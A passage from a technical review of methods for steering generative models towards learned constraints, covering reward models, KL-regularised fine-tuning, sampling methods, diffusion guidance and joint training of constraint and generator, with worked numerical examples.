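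This is a practical worry because overfitting produces such oscillations. A discriminator that memorises its training images has to give very different scores to a real image and a nearly identical generated one. Better diffusion models produce more of these near-identical pairs, so the danger is greatest for the models people most want to refine. Verine and colleagues propose a loss that fits the gradient directly, and report better samples than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of human and animal faces.

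### Demonstrations for language models

More recent work learns rewards for language models from experts' written solutions, with the aim of training models on tasks that have no verifier. According to *Escaping the Verifier*, Sun and van der Schaar showed in 2025 that a classifier trained on expert demonstrations works as a reward for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Escaping the Verifier* itself trains a critic to tell expert answers from the model's, while training the model to produce answers that the critic takes for an expert's.

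If the expert's solutions all begin with "Let us consider", a discriminator can use that phrase to separate them from the model's solutions without evaluating the mathematics. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) removes this shortcut by changing the training sets. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any model solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. Both sets then contain both styles, so style alone no longer separates them.

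The log-odds of this classifier now estimate how much more likely a solution is to come from the positive set than from the negative set, rather than ln(p_d/p). This makes f closer to a measure of correctness than of resemblance to the data. Checking whether two final answers agree is a simple kind of verification, although Fanconi and colleagues count the method as verifier-free because it needs only demonstrations. This check would be much harder for essays than for arithmetic problems.

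They tested the reward on school arithmetic, exam questions and clinical reasoning, with three language models on each. Training on the learned reward beat ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's solutions in seven of the nine combinations. This count overstates the method's advantage a little because it uses the best of three versions of the reward for each combination, and the versions differed greatly. For Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic, fine-tuning gave 70.1% correct answers, a reward that scored only the last token gave 85.8%, and one that scored every token gave 38.4%.

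### A classifier of attributes as the constraint

With labelled examples, the usual loss is again cross-entropy, which is −ln c(y|x) for a classifier c and an example x with label y. The average loss is lowest when c(y|x) equals the proportion of examples like x that have label y. As in the toxicity example of the previous section, setting f = ln c(y|x) and α = 1 turns the tilted distribution into the base model conditioned on the label, provided that the classifier's probabilities are correct for the base model's outputs.

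That condition can fail even when the labels are perfect. Toxic sentences are rare, so people often assemble a training set in which half the sentences are toxic. Suppose a classifier trained on this set gives an ambiguous sentence a 0.5 probability of being harmless. If only 10% of the base model's sentences are toxic, the odds that the sentence is harmless should be nine times higher, which makes the correct probability 0.9. The tilt therefore halves the sentence's weight relative to a plainly harmless one, when it should reduce it by only a tenth.

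At high constraint strengths, the tilt favours outputs that are unusually typical of the label. Suppose the classifier rates one sentence 0.97 and another 0.6, and both are probably fine. At α = 1, the tilt raises the first sentence's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 1.6. At α = 10, the factor is over 120.

*Latent Constraints*, by Engel, Hoffman and Roberts (2017), contains an early sign of such exaggeration. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a short vector and reconstruct it, and learned constraints on the vectors instead of the pictures. One constraint, which they called realism, came from a discriminator that told the vectors of real pictures from random vectors. Others came from attribute labels, such as hair colour. A separate classifier recognised the requested attributes in generated faces with 94.2% accuracy, compared with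 93.6% for real photographs. They suggest that the generated faces may have had more exaggerated features than real ones. When they added a penalty for moving far from the starting vector, accuracy fell to 92.8% and the faces were more varied.

### Scoring unfinished outputs

A classifier trained on finished sentences can't reliably judge unfinished ones, because a fragment such as "The film was not" may continue as praise or as a complaint. Sampling from the tilted distribution one token at a time requires knowing what the base model is likely to write next. Deng and colleagues derive the exact rule, which is to multiply the base probability of each token by the average of exp(f) over all the ways the base model might finish the text after it, then renormalise.

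Suppose that in the four-output model, A and B begin with one word, and C and D begin with another. The base model picks the second word 30% of the time. The average of exp(f) is 1 after the first word and 4.28 after the second, so at α = 1 the tilted model should pick the second word 64.7% of the time, which is the combined share of C and D in the tilted distribution. Averaging f before taking the exponential gives 61.9%, which is too low because it gives too little weight to the chance of reaching D.

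Deng and colleagues found that this rule takes too much computation to use for generation, since each candidate token needs many sampled endings. Training a network to predict the outcome from the beginning of a text takes less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes such networks, called outcome reward models, for mathematics. Each solution gets one label, correct or incorrect, and the training procedure copies it to every token. At each token, the network learns to predict whether the solution will end in the right answer. If a solution contains a blunder but reaches the right answer by luck, all its tokens are still labeled correct. Process reward models avoid this by using a separate label for each reasoning step, but somebody has to supply those labels.

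A score for an unfinished output also depends on the generator. One model may recover from a weak opening when another would not, so the same opening should score differently for each. A prediction made from a partial text can therefore become inaccurate when the generator changes, although a constraint on finished texts still means the same thing.

Image classifiers have the same difficulty with half-denoised pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021, in which the classifier is trained on pictures at every noise level to predict the probability of each label. The gradient of the log-probability then steers the denoising, as the gradient of the discriminator's log-odds does in the method of Kim and colleagues.

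Kim and colleagues report that classifier guidance improved the FID of a model of ImageNet pictures from 10.94 to 4.59. Precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that look real, rose from 0.69 to 0.82, while recall, the share of the real pictures' variety that the model covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Held-out real pictures score 0.75 on precision and 0.66 on recall, so the guided pictures were more typical than real ones and less varied. Adding the discriminator lowered FID further, to 3.18, but raised recall only to 0.53. On a newer model it raised recall much more, from 0.57 to 0.64.

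### Pairwise comparisons

People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves 6 or 7 out of 10, and easier to say which of two answers is better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers i and j to the same prompt, it sets

P(i preferred to j) = exp(f(i)) / ( exp(f(i)) + exp(f(j)) ) = σ( f(i) − f(j) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If C and D from the running example are answers with scores of 1 and 2, a judge should prefer D with probability σ(1), or 73.1%. The loss for each comparison is

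−ln σ( f(chosen) − f(rejected) ).

The loss is 0.313 if the judge picks D and 1.313 if the judge picks C. If judges pick D in 80 of 100 comparisons, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by ln(80/20), or 1.39. In practice, f is the standard reward model, a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a number.

The fitted gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently judges choose one over the other, which isn't always how much better it is. If one answer is plainly better but judges press the wrong button one time in ten, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, no matter how much better that answer is. The model also assumes that answers can be ranked on a single scale. If 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every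 pair.

Comparisons can also train a reward for partly denoised pictures. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, use a model similar to Bradley–Terry that treats the judge's uncertainty as a normal random variable. They add noise to both pictures in a pair and keep the human's choice as the label. The assumed uncertainty grows with the noise, so the reward is not trained to give confident verdicts on pictures in which little is visible. With their settings, a score gap of 0.2 between clean pictures implies a 92% probability that the human chose the higher-scoring one. When the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap implies a probability of only 58%.

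### The free constant for each prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference. Judges compare only answers to the same prompt, so the added constant can differ between prompts. If f(s, x), the score of answer x to prompt s, fits the data, then f(s, x) + c(s) fits equally well for any function c, and no number of such comparisons can determine c.

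The constant doesn't affect steering within a prompt, because it also cancels in the tilted distribution. But it matters when comparing scores across prompts or against a fixed threshold. A reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for a proof doesn't mean that the poem is better, and the comparison data don't justify a rule such as "show the answer only if its score is above zero". Such uses need additional data, such as absolute ratings.

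The same ambiguity can arise within a prompt. If judges compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, the data don't determine the gap between the pairs. Adding a single comparison across them may make the estimate worse. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first two a thousand times, but the first and third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 73%, and the third with probability 27%. In either case, the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap in the winner's favour grows, so the best fit puts the winner infinitely far ahead.

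If the mix of comparisons is fixed and one score is set to zero to remove the free constant, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the data grow. Real preference data are far from that limit because most answers appear in only a few comparisons. Zhu and colleagues see this imbalance as the cause of a familiar problem, in which a reward model's loss on new comparisons starts to rise after one pass through the training data. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass.

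### Outputs that the data do not cover

Suppose the four-output model has a fifth output, E, that it produces once in a million samples and that doesn't occur in the data. E has a 98% chance of never appearing in 20,000 draws. If it doesn't appear, a constraint function with f(E) = 0 and one with f(E) = 15 have exactly the same training loss, provided they agree on the other outputs, and very probably the same loss on held-out examples. At α = 1, however, the first gives E a probability of about one in two million, and the second gives it 62%. A generator that searches for high scores is therefore likely to find outputs that the function wrongly scores high.

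The data can also be ambiguous about outputs they do cover. If the preferred answer in every pair is both more accurate and longer, a function that measures length fits the data as well as one that measures accuracy. The two functions rank answers differently only when the less accurate answer is longer, and the data contain no such pairs. Real data are less extreme, but Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known difficulties of training on human preferences.

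A network's behavior in such cases depends on its architecture, its earlier training and chance. Deng and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bakhtin and colleagues, in which discriminators between human and machine text handled text from weaker language models fairly well but weren't robust to random changes in the text. Neither class in the training data contained randomly altered text. Developers can fill some of these gaps deliberately, as Fanconi and colleagues did with corrupted expert solutions, but only for errors they think to insert.

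Writing the learned function as code can also make it easier to inspect. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have language models write candidate reward functions as code and use an evolutionary search to find code that fits expert demonstrations. They tested the method on simulated robots, a grid world with written instructions and tasks on Android phones, and report accurate rewards that train strong agents. An engineer can read the program and work out how it would score an output that no demonstration resembles. The engineer has to decide whether that score is right, because the demonstrations can't show it.

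## How the generator is made to follow the constraint

Once f is fixed, developers still need to draw samples from the tilted distribution q*, or from something near it. Computing the weight p(x)·exp(αf(x)) of a given output x is easy, but it doesn't help much in finding outputs with large weights. Developers can retrain the generator to produce such outputs directly, which takes a lot of compute once and little extra afterwards. Or they can leave the generator unchanged and search among its outputs, which takes extra compute for every sample. Some recent methods for image generators combine the two.

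### Two directions of KL divergence

The generator being retrained, π, starts as a copy of the base model p and should end close to q*. Because KL divergence isn't symmetric, "close" can mean a small KL(q*‖π), the forward KL, or a small KL(π‖q*), the reverse KL. Both reach zero only when π equals q*, so the choice wouldn't matter if the network could represent q* exactly and training found the best solution. Real networks fall short of q*, and the two divergences favour different approximations.

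Suppose each output is a single number and q* is an equal mixture of two normal curves, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that π can only be a single normal curve, with a centre and width that training adjusts.

| Candidate for π | Forward KL(q*‖π), in nats | Reverse KL(π‖q*), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: centre 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow: centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

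The forward KL averages over samples from q*. Half of these lie near −3, where the narrow curve has almost no probability, so the forward KL is much lower for the wide curve. However, about 25% of the wide curve's outputs fall between −1 and 1, where q* has only 2% of its probability. The reverse KL averages over samples from π. Nearly everything the narrow curve produces is also common under q*, so its reverse KL is only about ln 2, which comes from covering just half of the target's probability. A narrow curve at −3 would have the same reverse KL, so the peak that the trained generator covers depends on where training starts. Researchers call the forward KL "mode-covering" and the reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak.

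### The distributional policy gradient

Minimising the forward KL amounts to ordinary training on samples from q*. Since nobody can draw those directly, one draws from some other distribution g and weights each sample by P(x)/g(x), where P(x) = p(x)·exp(αf(x)). For a sample x, the update to the generator's parameters θ is

θ ← θ + η·( P(x)/g(x) )·∇ ln π(x),

where η is a small step size. The unknown constant Z only rescales the step. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) gave this method the name distributional policy gradient. The obvious choice for g is π itself, but that version had difficulty converging, probably in part because the source of the samples kept changing. The paper therefore drew its samples from a separate g, and replaced g with a copy of π only when π did better on held-out data.

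Khalifa and colleagues kept this scheme but changed the test for replacing g. Their version works as follows:

1. Draw texts from g, which begins as the initial model.
2. Compute each text's weight and update π.
3. At intervals, estimate the forward KL from q* to π and from q* to g. If π is now closer, replace g with a copy of π.

Their ablation found that the replacement step made training converge faster.

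In the four-output model with α = 1 and g = p, the weights of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. If the generator has one adjustable log-weight per output, the average update raises D's log-weight at a rate of 0.541 and C's at 0.147, and lowers A's at 0.393 and B's at 0.295. These rates shrink to zero as π approaches q*.

The retrained generator takes no more compute to run than the original. The usual problem is that one rare text with an enormous weight can dominate a whole batch. The forward KL also covers only the peaks that g's samples reach. In the two-peaked example, if g has never produced a number near −3, the samples contain no evidence of that peak. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from the target intractable for this kind of training, and instead approximates the forward KL within each group of sampled answers.

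### The policy gradient with a KL penalty

Minimising the reverse KL is the same as maximising the reward with a KL penalty. The algorithm draws x from π, scores it, and computes its probability under both π and p. The reward is then

R(x) = αf(x) − ln( π(x)/p(x) ),

and the update is

θ ← θ + η·( R(x) − b )·∇ ln π(x),

where b is usually the average reward of recent samples. Subtracting b makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. During training, the developer has to keep p in memory alongside π and the constraint function.

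When π equals q*, R(x) is ln Z for every output (0.684 in the four-output model at α = 1), so the updates do not change π on average. Without the logarithmic term, R(D) would still be 2, compared with an average of 1.02, and training would continue towards a model that produces only D.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) compares the two algorithms and notes that the distributional policy gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with P(x)/π(x) as the reward. The KL-penalised reward is the logarithm of this quantity. If π produces one output exactly as often as q* does and another 100 times too rarely, the distributional policy gradient gives the rarer output 100 times the reward, while the KL-penalised reward for it is higher by only ln 100, or 4.6. This smaller difference makes the updates steadier, but it also does less to raise the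 probability of outputs that π produces too rarely. π also has to produce such an output before the output can be rewarded. In the two-peaked example, the narrow curve at 3 produces a negative number about once in 740 draws.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best distribution under a KL penalty gives some probability to every output that the base model can produce, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. But the proof only describes the optimum, which a real network may never reach. The probability can also be very small, as in the four-output model at α = 5, where A keeps only 0.0002.

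*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts this, and it needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. If the divisor stays fixed within each update, this is the distributional policy gradient with the reward in place of P.

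### Generators without computable probabilities

Both updates need the gradient of ln π(x), which can't be computed for a GAN. Hu and colleagues therefore use the forward KL for models with computable probabilities and the reverse KL for GANs, because that calculation doesn't require the probabilities.

Let π₀ be the generator before the update, and let q* be the tilted version of π₀. Then, up to a constant,

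KL(π‖q*) = −α·E_π[f] + KL(π‖π₀).

At the moment of the update, π equals π₀, so the second term is zero. This is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Only the gradient of the average score remains, which is easy to compute for a GAN. We generate an image from random numbers, score it, and apply the chain rule through the image to get the score's gradient with respect to the generator's parameters. A GAN's generator learns from its discriminator in the same way.

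This requires a differentiable f, so a word list or an external program cannot be used. The KL term vanishes only because it compares against the current generator. A penalty for moving away from the original base model would have a nonzero gradient after the first update, and computing it would again require probabilities.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

The simplest method that leaves the generator unchanged is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs only samples and scores, so the scorer can be either a hand-written program or a neural network. The n outputs can be generated in parallel.

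The result isn't the tilted distribution. With n = 4, the four-output model returns D 34% of the time, C 42%, and A or B 24%, for an average score of 1.10. The tilted distribution with the same average score would give D 42%, C 27%, and A or B 31%. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling them all changes nothing. It also can't make any output more than n times as common as before. Its divergence from the base model therefore grows slowly, but so does the score when good outputs are rare. (The weighted random pick that Deng and colleagues use does approach q* as n grows.)

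Rejection sampling gives exact samples from q*. If exp(αf(x)) never exceeds some limit M, one can draw x from the base model, accept it with probability exp(αf(x))/M, and otherwise try again. In the four-output model at α = 1, M is e², and the sampler accepts 26.8% of the draws, as the judge does in the Bayesian interpretation. Each accepted sample takes M/Z draws on average, which soon becomes too many for strong constraints on long texts.

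Eikema and colleagues let the user set M too low and cap the acceptance probability at 1. If M is only e in the example, the sampler accepts 56% of draws, but D makes up 18% of the results instead of 37%. They prove that the total variation distance from q* (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most the share of q* that lies above the cap. In the example, this bound is 0.373 and the actual distance is 0.193. The samples can also come from a retrained generator instead of the base model, if its probabilities can be computed. The method therefore works well as a second stage after the distributional policy gradient, as in the biography experiment, where they kept one text in ten.

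### Markov chains

Instead of starting afresh for each candidate, one can take a single output and keep editing it. Markov chain methods treat the sum −ln p(x) − αf(x) as an energy, U(x), so that q*(x) is proportional to exp(−U(x)) and low-energy outputs are the likely ones. The best-known recipe is Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Start with any output x.
2. Draw a modified version x′ from a proposal distribution g(x′|x), for example by replacing one word.
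3. Accept x′ with probability min( 1, exp(U(x) − U(x′))·g(x|x′)/g(x′|x) ). Otherwise keep x.
4. Repeat many times and return the last output.

Only the difference in energy matters, so Z is never needed. Suppose each proposal in the four-output model picks one of the other three outputs at random. The chain always accepts a move from A to D but accepts only 54% of moves from D to A. Under q*, the flow from A to D is proportional to 0.202 × 1 and the flow back to 0.373 × 0.54, which is also 0.202. The same balance holds for every pair, so once the chain reaches q* it stays there.

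*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) applied this to sentences. Its energy combined a classifier's score for the wanted attribute with a fluency score from BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. Each step masked a random word and used BERT to propose a replacement. The classifier scored only complete sentences, which is easier than scoring unfinished ones. But each chain made 8 to 15 passes over the sentence, and BERT's fluency score needs a separate calculation for every position. A 20-word sentence therefore takes 160 to 300 proposals with 20 calculations each, or 3,200 to 6,000 calculations in all.

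A chain can also get stuck. With small edits, it may have to pass through many bad sentences to get from one good sentence to a very different one, just as a chain at 3 in the two-peaked example has to cross the valley around 0. The theory guarantees that the chain eventually reaches q*, but provides no practical test of whether it has. When Eikema and colleagues compared methods at similar computing costs, chains of local edits produced much worse text than methods that draw whole new texts from a good proposal.

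Gradients can suggest better edits. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, replaced each word with a vector y that holds one adjustable number for every word in the vocabulary. They then repeated the update

y ← y − η·∇U(y) + noise,

known as Langevin dynamics, and finally chose a word for each position from among those that the language model considered likely. In a test of writing the missing middle of a story, human judges rated the coherence of the whole story at 2.96, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient method and 2.70 for a model that saw only the beginning.

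Langevin dynamics converges to its target distribution if the outputs are continuous, the noise is right and the steps are small enough. Words aren't continuous, and Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) show in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that COLD and two related samplers don't converge to their intended distributions. They tested samplers on a toy two-word language for which they could calculate the target exactly, and COLD ended far from it. MuCoLa, which moves to the nearest real word after each step, came close for some step sizes but never matched it. Du and colleagues instead use the gradient to propose real words and then apply the Metropolis–Hastings test, which restores convergence. They concede that an incorrect sampler may still write better text if its errors happen to be useful, but in their experiments the correct samplers generally did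 better.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Guidance adds the gradient of f to each denoising step of a diffusion model. Let x_t be the partly denoised picture at step t, let μ(x_t) be the model's usual estimate for the next picture, and let v_t be the variance of the noise that the sampler adds in this step. Guided sampling uses

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) + v_t·α·∇f( x̂₀(x_t) ) + √v_t·ε,

where ε is standard normal noise and the gradient is with respect to x_t. The picture x̂₀(x_t) is the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to x_t. A result called Tweedie's formula gives this average directly from the diffusion network's output.

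The gradient is only approximate because f applies to clean pictures and x_t isn't one. To sample from q*, the sampler would need the gradient of

ln E[ exp(αf(x₀)) | x_t ],

where x₀ ranges over the clean pictures that the base model might reach from x_t. The usual method averages the pictures first and then scores the average. Suppose that x_t could equally well turn into −3 or 3 in the two-peaked example, and that f is 1 at both peaks and 0 halfway between them. At α = 1 the exact quantity is 1, since every possible result is good, but the approximation scores the midpoint and returns 0. For a very noisy photograph, the average is a blur unlike anything in f's training data. As the noise clears, fewer clean pictures remain possible and the error shrinks.

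Training a classifier on noisy pictures, as Dhariwal and Nichol did, avoids the blur. If the classifier is perfect and α = 1, guidance by its log-probability is exact except for the error from taking a finite number of steps. Guidance at other values of α is not exact, because multiplying the noisy classifier's gradient by α doesn't give the gradient of the log of the average of exp(αf).

Guidance also requires the gradient of f at every step, and usually the gradient of the diffusion network, so a guided sample may take two or three times as much compute as an unguided one.

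### Searching first and training afterwards

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, use guidance and search to produce training data. Their method alternates between two phases:

1. Search. At each denoising step, draw several candidates from the current model, using the gradient of f if there is one. Then choose among them with importance weights, so that the finished pictures roughly follow the tilted version of the current model.
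2. Training. Adjust the model to make the whole denoising paths of those pictures more probable, which reduces the forward KL.

The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 40 animal prompts. The constraint was a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's looks. The table also includes two measures not used in training: ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, and diversity, the average visual difference between pictures.

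| Model | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Policy gradient (DDPO) | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Gradient of f through the denoising steps (DRaFT) | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Search and training | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Search and training, with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |

The new method reached the highest score and lost the least diversity, although its diversity of 0.53 is still well below 0.65. The ImageReward figures for the two competitors, DDPO and DRaFT, are unreliable because their standard deviations over three runs were 1.01 and 0.64. Without the KL penalty, the tilts accumulate from round to round, so the method has no fixed q* to converge to.

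Search seems to be the important part of the method. When Lee and colleagues only reweighted the current model's own samples, the aesthetic score didn't rise, as one would expect if those samples contained few good pictures. The search-based method also worked for designing DNA sequences, where a second network, trained on separate data, checked the results. Search makes training slow, and the other main limitation Lee and colleagues name is that Tweedie's formula gives poor estimates at high noise.

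### Choosing the initial noise

Some newer image generators take only one to four steps and add no noise along the way, so the initial noise z determines the output G(z). One can then steer the model by changing the distribution of z without changing G.

Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, build on the fact that the outputs follow q* exactly if one multiplies the probability of each z by exp(αf(G(z))) and renormalises. For example, suppose a ten-sided die drives the four-output model, with faces 1 to 4 giving A, 5 to 7 giving B, 8 and 9 giving C, and 10 giving D. If the die is loaded so that 8 and 9 are each 2.72 times as likely as any face from 1 to 7, and 10 is 7.39 times as likely, D comes up 37.3% of the time, as it should at α = 1. This works in general because all values of z that lead to the same output have the same score,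 so their probabilities, and therefore their total, are multiplied by the same factor.

Shin and colleagues train a second, smaller network to turn ordinary random noise into noise from the loaded distribution. Training minimises the reverse KL and needs only scores, not gradients of f. They compared it with best-of-n on three tasks, each with a different constraint: the aesthetic score for pictures, a classifier for whether a text is about a given topic, and a hand-written formula that rewards a varied mix of shapes in a protein's backbone.

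| Task | Base model's score | Best-of-n: score and relative cost | Learned noise: score and relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 6.09 | 6.57 (n = 32), 44× | 6.46, 2.6× |
| Texts | 0.14 | 0.96 (n = 64), 218× | 0.94, 2.5× |
| Proteins | −0.85 | −0.29 (n = 256), 260× | 0.81, 2.2× |

On proteins, the learned noise gave results far beyond the best of 256 draws. Retraining the generator itself by policy gradient produced only backbones that no amino-acid sequence could plausibly fold into. Freezing the generator helps prevent such damage, but it also confines the method to outputs within the base model's range. The loaded distribution gives q* exactly, but the network only approximates that distribution, and its training objective can cause it to miss some of the peaks.

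In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) train a network to correct the given noise z instead of replacing it. Training randomly varies the network's suggested correction for one z, runs the generator on each variant, and updates the network to favour the variants that score above the group's average. The corrected noise keeps its original length, and a penalty on the size of the suggested correction puts an upper limit on the KL divergence from ordinary noise.

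On the image generator SDXL-Turbo, a single correction of the noise raised the aesthetic score from 5.34 to 5.46, while generating 800 images and keeping the best reached 5.71. Correcting 50 different noises and keeping the best image reached 5.95 with an eighth as many generator runs. On scores from two learned models of human preference, a single correction achieved 59% and 74% of the gain from keeping the best of 800 images.

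The saving is greatest when f is slow to compute. Kim, Kim and Ye also optimised the share of generated protein backbones that were designable. A backbone is designable if a sequence designed for it is predicted to fold into nearly the same shape. Checking one backbone takes several runs of two other networks. On a medium-sized generator, correction raised the designable share from 15% to 31%, compared with 28% for a search that made 480 checks per protein. Training used about 36,000 checks, as many as that search uses for 75 proteins. Correction also made the proteins slightly more alike.

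### The methods side by side

The costs in the table are for drawing one output after any training is complete.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per sample | Is the target exactly q*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional policy gradient | Generator's parameters and probabilities; scores | One generation | Yes, but the network only approximates it |
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | Generator's parameters and probabilities; scores | One generation | Yes, but the network may drop peaks |
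| Gradient of f through a GAN | Gradients of the generator and f | One generation | Only for the current generator, at each update |
| Best-of-n | Samples and scores | n generations | No |
| Rejection sampling | Samples, scores and an upper limit on f | M/Z generations on average | Yes |
| Metropolis–Hastings | Probabilities up to a constant; scores | Often thousands of network evaluations | Yes, in the limit of a long chain |
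| Langevin dynamics on relaxed text | Gradients of the language model and f | Many gradient steps | No |
| Diffusion guidance | Gradients of f and usually of the generator | Perhaps two or three generations | No, except with a perfect noisy classifier at α = 1 |
| Search and training | Generator's parameters; scores, with gradients optional | One generation | No, the target moves with each round |
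| Learned initial noise | Control of the noise; scores | Two to three generations | Yes, but the network only approximates it |

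## Training the constraint and the generator together

Most of the methods described so far fix f before training the generator. Hu and colleagues instead train the two together, so f keeps learning from the generator's newest outputs. They tested this on pictures and sentences in 2018. Several groups returned to the idea in 2025 and 2026, mainly because generators learn to exploit a reward that never changes.

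### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies a generator with its ordinary training loss, and a constraint function of a fixed form with trainable parameters. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw some real examples and some samples from the current generator, and weight the samples to stand in for the tilted distribution q*.
2. Update f by the contrastive gradient, using the real examples and the weighted samples.
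3. Update the generator towards q*, using the forward KL for a language model and the reverse KL for a GAN. In both cases, the update also includes the ordinary training loss.
4. Go back to the first step, and stop when training converges.

Each tilt starts from the current generator, so only the ordinary loss and the repeated corrections to f keep the generator from drifting further and further towards high scores.

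If f can give any output any score and we ignore the ordinary loss, f stops changing when q* equals the data distribution, and the generator stops changing when f gives every output the same score. Both are true only when the generator reproduces the data exactly. So if training succeeds completely, the learned constraint ends up flat and no longer ranks one output above another. A constraint that measures only body parts would also end up flat, but the generator could still differ from the data in ways that body parts don't reveal.

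### The difference from a GAN

This is close to how a GAN trains, with f in place of the discriminator. Hu and colleagues point out that f gets its negative examples from q*, whereas a GAN's discriminator gets them from the generator.

A small example shows why this could matter. The only outputs are A and B. Each makes up half of the data, but the generator starts by producing A 80% of the time. In each round, A's score relative to B's changes by twice the gap between A's share of the data and its share of the negative examples. The generator then moves all the way to its tilted distribution at α = 1. The table gives the percentage of the generator's outputs that are A after each round.

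| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f frozen after its first update | 80 | 69 | 55 | 40 | 27 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Negatives from the generator | 80 | 69 | 45 | 26 | 19 | 23 | 39 | 63 | 78 |
| Negatives from q* | 80 | 69 | 52 | 42 | 41 | 45 | 49 | 52 | 52 |

The first update, which is the same in all three rows, correctly lowers A's score because A is too common. If f then stays frozen, every later round applies the same push, and A disappears even though it makes up half of the data.

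When the negatives come from the generator, f keeps lowering A's score while A's share is above 50%. By the time the share reaches 50%, the score is strongly negative, so the generator overshoots. The score then has to rise all the way back, and the share keeps swinging between about 20% and 80%.

With negatives from q*, the second update accounts for how much f already shifts the output. The generator still produces 69% A, but its tilted version produces only 55%, so f hardly lowers A's score any further and the swings die out.

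Real GANs are better behaved than the case in the middle row, because the usual cross-entropy loss also limits how extreme a discriminator's scores can get for a given generator. Sampling from q* is limited too, because reweighting can't add outputs that the generator doesn't yet produce.

### People in new poses

In the first experiment, the model had to redraw a person in a new pose, using examples from DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. The base model was a single network that turned a photograph and key points for the pose directly into pixels. Its ordinary loss already included the pixel-by-pixel distance from the true photograph and the loss from a standard discriminator.

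Hu and colleagues added the body-part constraint. Its learned component is a parser, a network that estimates which body part each pixel belongs to. They trained the parser on a separate dataset of labelled images of people, then froze it in one version and kept training it with the generator in the other.

They measured results with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of a generated picture with those of the true photograph and equals 1 when the two are identical. Annotators also ranked the three models' pictures for 200 test cases.

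| Model | SSIM | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.676 | 3% |
| With frozen constraint | 0.679 | 12% |
| With jointly trained constraint | 0.727 | 77% |

The rankings add up to 92% because a tie did not count for any model. The frozen constraint barely helped. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the parser's training data, which may not have resembled the fashion photographs.

This explanation leaves two possible reasons why joint training succeeded. The parser may have become better at parsing fashion photographs, or it may have benefited from adapting to the generator's current mistakes. A parser trained on labelled fashion photographs and then frozen would have distinguished between them, but the paper doesn't include one. Joint training also uses no body-part labels, so the contrastive gradient could change the meaning of the category that began as "left leg" if another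 division of the picture better separated real pictures from generated ones. The paper evaluates the generated pictures but not the parser's accuracy, so the constraint may have drifted from its original meaning while becoming more useful.

The frozen constraint was also learned, so the table compares a constraint learned elsewhere with one that kept adapting. It does not show how either would perform against a hand-written rule.

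Hu and colleagues also tried the GAN-style variant, which takes its negatives from the generator instead of q*. (Their poster calls it an energy-based GAN.) Its SSIM was 0.716, 0.011 below the full method's, so it achieved almost four fifths of that method's gain over the base model. They suspect that samples from q* make better negatives, but they don't claim to have shown it. It is also unclear what the 0.011 difference reflects, because the base model returns exactly one picture for each photograph and pose, and tilting a distribution with one possible output changes nothing. Strictly, q* and the generator would then be identical. The weights can make a difference only if they compare pictures of different people in different poses, and the paper, which leaves the inputs out of its notation, doesn't settle whether they do.

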